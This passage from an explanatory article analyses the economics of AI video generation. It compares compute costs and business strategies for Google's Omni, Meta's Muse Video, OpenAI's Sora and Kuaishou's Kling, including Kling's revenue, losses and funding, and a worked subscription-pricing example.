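Google hasn't published the number of users, and 10 million may be far off, but the calculation shows why a monthly cap matters. With Sora's original allowance, the same 10 million users could have made 9 billion ten-second clips a month, which would take at least 480,000 of these GPUs.

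The allowance per person is generous compared with chat, though. By the Veo 3.1 estimate, three clips take as much chip time as roughly 16,000 short answers from the 14-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example. Gemini's models may be much larger, which would lower that number. Even so, Google used a fair amount of computing on each person who tried free video in the same autumn that it restricted free chat, so it must have expected some benefit from those users beyond what they paid.

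### Advertisers and a ready-made audience

One likely benefit for Google is more video on YouTube. Google pays once to make a clip but can show ads each time someone watches it. If a ten-second clip cost 30 cents to make and Google kept 10 cents in ad income for every thousand views, the clip would pay for itself after 3,000 views.

However, most clips never get 3,000 views, and not all of those views would be a gain for Google. YouTube already has more video than anyone can watch, so someone who watches an AI clip may be watching it instead of a video that a person filmed at no cost to Google. AI video adds to advertising income only if people stay longer or watch more advertisements, or if advertisers pay more to reach them.

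Google could put Omni in Shorts and Vids, where people were already making video, while OpenAI had to build an audience for Sora. SpaceX already had an audience on X but still pulled back, so an audience alone doesn't guarantee that a company will keep investing.

Advertisers are a more convincing source of income because they have money to spend and constantly need new material. Luk (2026) begins *Introducing Gemini Omni Flash in Google Vids* with business owners launching products and marketers trying to attract attention. When Google opened Omni to developers, it also put a cheaper image model into Google Ads, which suggests that video might go there next. Meta named small businesses' marketing material as a use for its new models, and two of its nine Muse Video prompts are for advertisements, for a kettle and a fizzy lemonade. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta debuts Muse Image* that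 advertisers would soon get the image model.

A bakery that spends $500 a month on Instagram advertisements might need four attempts to get a good ten-second clip. Together, the attempts would cost $2.80 at Google's price for developers. If the new advertisement worked well enough that the bakery raised its budget by 1%, Meta would gain $5 a month, which would more than cover the cost of the clip. OpenAI had much less to gain from the same clip, because the bakery would probably have paid to run it on Instagram or YouTube.

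But Meta also earns that $5 if the bakery makes the clip with a competitor's model and uploads it. Meta gains from having its own model only if more businesses make videos when they can do it while buying an ad, or if Meta would otherwise have to pay a supplier. The first seems likely for small businesses with no design staff and less likely for large companies that already employ an agency.

Google and Meta have both said publicly that they want businesses to use these tools. Their announcements give no figures for how much extra advertising AI video brings in, so the bakery's 1% is only an example. Advertising still best explains why these two companies went on when OpenAI pulled back. It explains the contrast with SpaceX less well, because SpaceX also sells advertising, on X.

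### Can other businesses pay for it?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Omni had lost $1 million a day, as Sora reportedly did, its loss for the quarter would have been about a third of a percent of that profit. Alphabet's advertising income was also still growing. People clicked on 8% more Google ads than a year earlier, and each click cost advertisers 4% more (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together, these increases would raise income from clicks by about 12%.

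Alphabet's spending was growing even faster. Its free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus spending on things like buildings and equipment, was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter. A company can report a profit and still run short of cash because its accounts spread the cost of a data centre over many years, while it has to pay builders and chip suppliers much sooner.

Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion, or 121% of its cash from operations. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes. It would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year.

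Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts Alphabet's planned investment for 2026 at up to $205 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. Meta's free cash flow had turned negative by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion in commitments that stretch past 2031, more than five times the upper limit of its 2026 plan.

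If video costs Google and Meta about as much as Sora cost OpenAI, it is a very small part of this spending. A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which is less than 0.2% of Alphabet's maximum spending for 2026 and about 0.25% of Meta's. Cancelling a product of that size would do little to restore either company's free cash flow.

OpenAI could also afford Sora's losses, but it still closed Sora. Plenty of cash lets a company wait for a product to succeed, but doesn't give it a reason to want the product. Tighter cash could also push Google and Meta towards Musk's measure, revenue per GPU.

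### Do video models help build robots?

A model that can predict the next few seconds of a scene has learned something about how objects move. That could help in building world models, the simulations that OpenAI's Sora team turned to for training robots.

Google has projects that could form such a programme. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page promises "a leap in world understanding", and Google claims that Omni has a better intuitive grasp of gravity, kinetic energy and fluids. The lab's other projects include Genie, which generates worlds that users can explore; SIMA, an agent that learns in virtual 3D worlds; and Gemini Robotics. We can only infer from these company statements that work on Omni makes the robots better. Google would need to compare robots trained with and without Omni to measure any improvement.

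Meta's July announcement covers pictures, creators, businesses and a language model that can plan together with the image generator, but it doesn't mention robots. The research explanation is therefore weaker for Meta, though its researchers may have unannounced plans.

Research can't fully explain why a company runs a consumer product, since OpenAI kept the Sora researchers and closed the app. Google could have done the same with Omni and saved the chips it uses to make free clips for YouTube users. Researchers do learn from public use which requests fail and which results people keep, but a much smaller group of testers could provide a lot of that information.

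The research case for keeping video may depend more on how a company organises its models. Greg Brockman said OpenAI dropped Sora partly because it was separate from GPT. Google presents Omni as part of Gemini, and says it draws on Gemini's knowledge of history, science and culture. If Omni and Gemini's language models share much of their training, improving the language models should also improve video, and Google would save less by dropping video. Google hasn't published enough about Omni's design for outsiders to tell how much training they share.

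Meta was also rebuilding its AI lab. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, reorganised the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Fortune described the new models as part of an effort to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A high ranking in video helps show that the lab can compete. SpaceX was also trying to catch up, but it moved resources from video to coding, so being behind can push a company towards video or away from it.

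### What the accounts could hide

Alphabet's results don't show whether Omni makes or loses money. Its income is probably split across several headings, with developers' payments counted under cloud, Shorts advertisements under YouTube and AI Ultra under subscriptions. Those totals could hide a large loss on free clips or a healthy profit on paid ones.

With Omni 1.2, Google doubled the number of requests that paying developers could make in a given time, according to TrustList. That would be a strange decision if each sale lost money and used up scarce chips, especially alongside a 30% price cut. The simplest explanation is that the price at least covers the cost of running the model, but Google may instead be accepting losses while Sora's former users look for a replacement.

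Meta has disclosed even less, because it hasn't published a price for Muse Video. When it opens the model to the public, the free allowance will be more informative than the announcement. A limit of a few free clips a month would suggest Meta is as worried about chips as Google is. Unlimited free clips on Instagram would mean it has found a very cheap way to make them or expects advertisers to pay for them.

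## Does anyone make money from AI video?

Kling, the video generator with the best-documented finances, brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year but lost about 1.9 billion yuan ($280 million) in 2025. But it probably charges more for an average clip than it spends on chips to make it, so the cost of generation alone doesn't rule out a profit. The harder problem is earning enough from clips to pay for research and training while competitors cut their prices.

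Revenue is easier to find out than margin or profit. The margin on a clip is its price minus the cost of the chips used to make it, and profit after training also subtracts the cost of developing the model. Kuaishou, Kling's parent company, has published Kling's revenue and net loss because Kuaishou's shares trade in Hong Kong, but those figures don't show the margin on a clip. ByteDance, which makes Seedance, and Runway, a US company that sells video tools to film-makers and advertisers, are private and don't have to publish accounts.

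### Kling's revenue

The annual figures come from Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), a July filing about new investment in Kling. The table converts yuan to dollars at the filing's rate of about 6.8 to the dollar.

| Period | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Third quarter of 2025 | over 300 million yuan ($44 million) | – |
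| All of 2025 | about 1.1 billion yuan ($160 million) | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | over 650 million yuan ($95 million) | over 300% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | over 850 million yuan ($125 million) | over 200% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (forecast) | about 850 million yuan ($125 million) | about 180% |

The data for the 2025 quarter comes from The Standard's *Kuaishou Technology posts 167pc rise in net profit for nine months*, and the growth rate for early 2026 comes from Quartr's *Kuaishou Technology (1024) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. Kuaishou (2026) announced the second-quarter figures in August. The last row is a brokers' forecast that DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* still used the day after Kuaishou published its third-quarter results.

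Kling's sales growth slowed sharply after March 2026, though the growth rates don't show it. In March, its revenue was running at about $500 million a year, or roughly 850 million yuan a quarter. Revenue for the whole second quarter was only slightly higher, so sales had hardly grown since March. If the brokers were right, sales didn't grow in the third quarter either.

Sales may have picked up again since then. Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said Kling's billings rose after the company released Kling 4.0 to everyone on 15 October (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). Billings include money that customers pay in advance, so they can rise before revenue does.

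DoNews also reports, apparently by mistake, that Kling grew almost 90% in a single quarter. 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) gives that figure for Vanchin, a separate Kuaishou service that runs AI models for other companies.

### Who pays for it?

Kling sells subscriptions to people who make video seriously but may not work for a studio, whom Kuaishou calls "prosumers", and sells API access to businesses. API sales brought in about 60% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 30% a year earlier, according to internal data obtained for *冲刺“全球视频大模型第一股”！每经独家透视可灵AI* (温 and 李, 2026).

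A few very large customers accounted for more than 80% of those API sales, or about half of Kling's total revenue. Eight of its ten largest API customers between January and May were outside China. They included video apps and companies that provide AI models to other developers. Many of Kling's users may therefore never have visited its website. Kling told 温 and 李 that these platforms served countless small professional customers and might need Kling more than it needed them.

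That dependence makes Kling's revenue fragile. Three of the large foreign customers spent less in April because of competition, which fits the slowdown after March. A platform that offers several models can send its users' requests to a cheaper one without the users doing anything.

Kuaishou's two categories don't show how much casual users pay, but it can't be much. *终究是可灵扛下了所有？* (黄, 2026) puts Kling's users at more than 100 million, which probably counts everyone who has signed up. Subscriptions brought in about $38 million in the first quarter, or roughly 13 cents a month for each of those users, so most of them must pay nothing.

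Kuaishou has been designing Kling for people who make video professionally. Version 4.0 makes clips of up to 30 seconds and lets users control several frames within a shot. They can also correct part of a clip without regenerating all of it, which should reduce the number of failed attempts they pay for. A faster, cheaper version, 4.0 Flash, is for advertisements and short dramas, the very short serials that people watch on their phones. The makers of an animated feature film also used Kling in 4K production, according to ITBear科技资讯's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026).

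### Does a clip earn more than it costs?

Kling's margin can be roughly estimated for December 2025. Kuaishou put Kling's revenue that month at an annual rate of $240 million, or $20 million a month, and Kling was making about 30 million clips a month. That is an average of about 67 cents in revenue per clip, counting free ones.

We estimated earlier that an eight-second clip takes about 15 cents of chip time on a model as efficient as Veo 3.1 and 40 cents on one like Seedance 1.5. If those estimates apply to Kling, it spent between $4.5 million and $12 million a month making clips and kept at least 40% of its revenue. If its chips also sat idle as often as Sora's pattern of use suggests, the higher estimate would rise to about 65 cents a clip, leaving almost no margin.

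This is only a rough test, because Kling's clips vary in length, Kuaishou may pay quite different prices for chips, and the clip count is an estimate. Still, the average clip earned more than it cost in all three cases.

Kling's overall loss is much more certain. In 2025 it had revenue of 1.1 billion yuan and a net loss of 1.9 billion, so it spent about 3 billion yuan, or 2.7 yuan for every yuan it earned. If customers' payments at least covered the cost of making clips, Kling's other costs were at least 1.9 billion yuan.

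That is about ten times the $28 million estimated earlier for developing a leading video model. Kling may have trained several models, and it also pays for staff and marketing. The estimate may also be too low for a company trying to stay among the leaders. Kuaishou has released more than 30 major updates to Kling since June 2024.

### When might Kling break even?

Kling lost several hundred million yuan before tax in the first quarter of 2026, according to data 温 and 李 obtained. In 2025 it lost an average of 475 million yuan a quarter on revenue of 275 million. Its quarterly revenue is now above 650 million, so the first-quarter loss was probably smaller relative to sales, though not necessarily in yuan.

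A person inside the business said Kling would first break even for a quarter at the end of 2028. An industry analyst expected video models in general to need at least two or three more years, until computing was plentiful and cheap enough. Kuaishou and Kling didn't respond to questions about the data.

On 30 October, Kling completed a funding round of about 19.8 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) (温, 2026, *可灵AI增资完成总额约198亿元，引入金蝶、沐曦等投资者*). That would cover ten years of losses at the 2025 rate. The deal valued Kling at about $18 billion, or 36 times its annual revenue at the March rate, so the investors were paying for growth they expected later.

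The investors can also demand their money back, with simple interest of 8% a year, if Kling hasn't sold shares to the public by the end of October 2031. If all of them did so after five years, Kling would owe them almost 28 billion yuan.

Kuaishou expects capital spending of 26 billion yuan in 2026, mostly on computing for Kling and its other large models, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). That is more than seven times Kling's annualized second-quarter revenue, though the chips will last several years and other models use them too. The newspaper puts 2025 spending at about 11 billion yuan. Quartr's *Kuaishou Technology (1024) Q4 2025 earnings summary* instead gives 11 billion as the increase from 2025 to 2026, which would put 2025 spending at 15 billion.

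Most of this year's spending came in the first half, and Kuaishou plans to rent more of the chips Kling uses from now on. Renting spreads out the payments and makes it easier to cut back if demand falls. It may not make clips cheaper to produce, especially if chip rents in China are rising as they did on the trading platforms that track Nvidia chips.

Kuaishou itself made a net loss of 960 million yuan in the third quarter, after a profit of about 4.5 billion a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). DoNews blames much of the loss on Kling because research spending rose 42%, but that increase was about 1.5 billion yuan, little more than a quarter of the fall in profit. Kuaishou's total revenue fell by almost 4 billion yuan over the same period, as advertising and live streaming shrank. Some of Kling's computing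 costs may be recorded outside the research budget, so its full effect could be larger.

### Seedance and the fall in prices

Seedance is Kling's strongest competitor in China. In July, Seedance 2.0 was one of two models ranked above Meta's Muse Video on Arena's text-to-video list. By August, Seedance could make 30-second clips while Kling was limited to 15 seconds, according to 黄. DoNews reports that Seedance has reached nearly 95% of the short-drama industry, though companies that use it may also use Kling.

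Short dramas show that AI video can make money for companies that don't sell the model. By September, Kuaishou's app had more than four times as many active short dramas on an average day as in January. The companies behind these dramas and similar entertainment more than doubled their advertising spending in a year. If most of the dramas were made with Seedance, Kuaishou was earning advertising money from video that its competitor's model had generated.

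ByteDance plans to invest about 200 billion yuan a year, nearly eight times as much as Kuaishou, but it still seems short of computing power for Seedance. An investor who spoke to 温 and 李 under a pseudonym said ByteDance had to serve its own products first and couldn't meet every outside customer's demand. Some customers may go to Kuaishou's Kling when Seedance is busy or more expensive.

Copyright disputes have also limited Seedance abroad. Another investor, Sun Wanying, thought this gave Kling an advantage that would last only until ByteDance resolved the disputes. Kling earns nearly 80% of its revenue outside China, so it has a lot to lose if Seedance becomes easier to buy abroad.

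Open models also put pressure on prices. 黄 reports that MiniMax H3, an open model from another Chinese company, has pushed API prices down to 0.09 yuan a second, or about 13 cents for ten seconds. That is less than a fifth of what Google charges for Omni at 720p. Anyone with enough chips can run an open model and sell clips from it, so competition tends to push the price towards the cost of computing. Kling can charge more only while customers think its clips are better or easier to control.

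Cheap models can also help companies that sell tools. Runway already offers Google's Omni alongside its own models, so it can earn a subscription fee without training the model that makes the clip. But it has to pay Google for each clip Omni makes, and it gains little if customers can get the same results directly from Google.

### A $30 subscription

Suppose a service charges $30 a month for 100 clips, each ten seconds long at 720p. Most subscribers won't use all of them, and the seller's profit depends on how many they leave unused:

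break-even share = monthly price ÷ (clips included × cost per clip)

The table uses the lower estimates of chip cost from earlier sections, at $2.74 an hour for an H100.

| If a clip cost as much as | Cost per clip | Cost of all 100 clips | Seller loses money above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters, 4 passes and sparse attention | $0.08 | $8 | never |
| Veo 3.1, estimated | $0.24 | $24 | never |
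| **Seedance 1.5, estimated** | $0.61 | $61 | 49% of the allowance |
| Seedance 1.5, with idle chips | $0.98 | $98 | 31% of the allowance |

These figures cover only chips. If the customer subscribes through Apple's app store and Apple takes 30%, the seller receives $21. It would then lose money on the Veo-like model if the customer used more than 88% of the allowance, and on the Seedance-like model if the customer used more than 34%.

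Profit depends on average use across all subscribers. If 60 out of every 100 subscribers make ten clips a month for fun, and the other 40 are professionals who use their full 100 clips, the average is 46. At 61 cents a clip, the seller spends about $28 per subscriber and makes a small profit. If 20 of the casual users get bored and cancel, the average rises to 55 clips and the seller loses about $3.50 per subscriber. Its total computing bill falls, but it no longer receives those users' fees, which helped cover the cost of the professionals' clips.

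Credits reduce this risk. The seller gives each subscriber a set number of credits and charges more of them for longer or sharper clips, so a customer can't spend the allowance on 100 expensive 4K clips. Customers who need more can buy extra credits. If those sold for 70 cents a clip, the seller would make 9 cents on each extra clip that cost it 61 cents, and it would no longer lose the most money on the customers who made the most clips.

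Professionals are more likely to accept those charges because they compare them with the cost of making the video another way. An advertising agency that can replace a $2,000 day of filming won't care much whether four attempts cost $2.80 or $5. Someone making a joke for friends might give up as soon as they're asked to pay.

### Why a free feed is harder

A free social feed has no subscription income to cover the cost of its clips. In the autumn of 2025, Sora's average daily user made about seven clips a day. Even at 24 cents a clip, someone who did that every day would cost OpenAI about $50 a month. If OpenAI earned 10 cents in advertising per thousand views, as in the earlier YouTube example, it would need about 500,000 views a month to cover that user's clips.

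Feeds of ordinary video avoid this expense because users film their own clips. An AI feed could avoid much of it if most people only watched. If one user in a hundred made seven clips a day and the rest made none, the chips would cost about 50 cents a month per user, which advertising might cover. But on Sora, people made something on most of their return visits.
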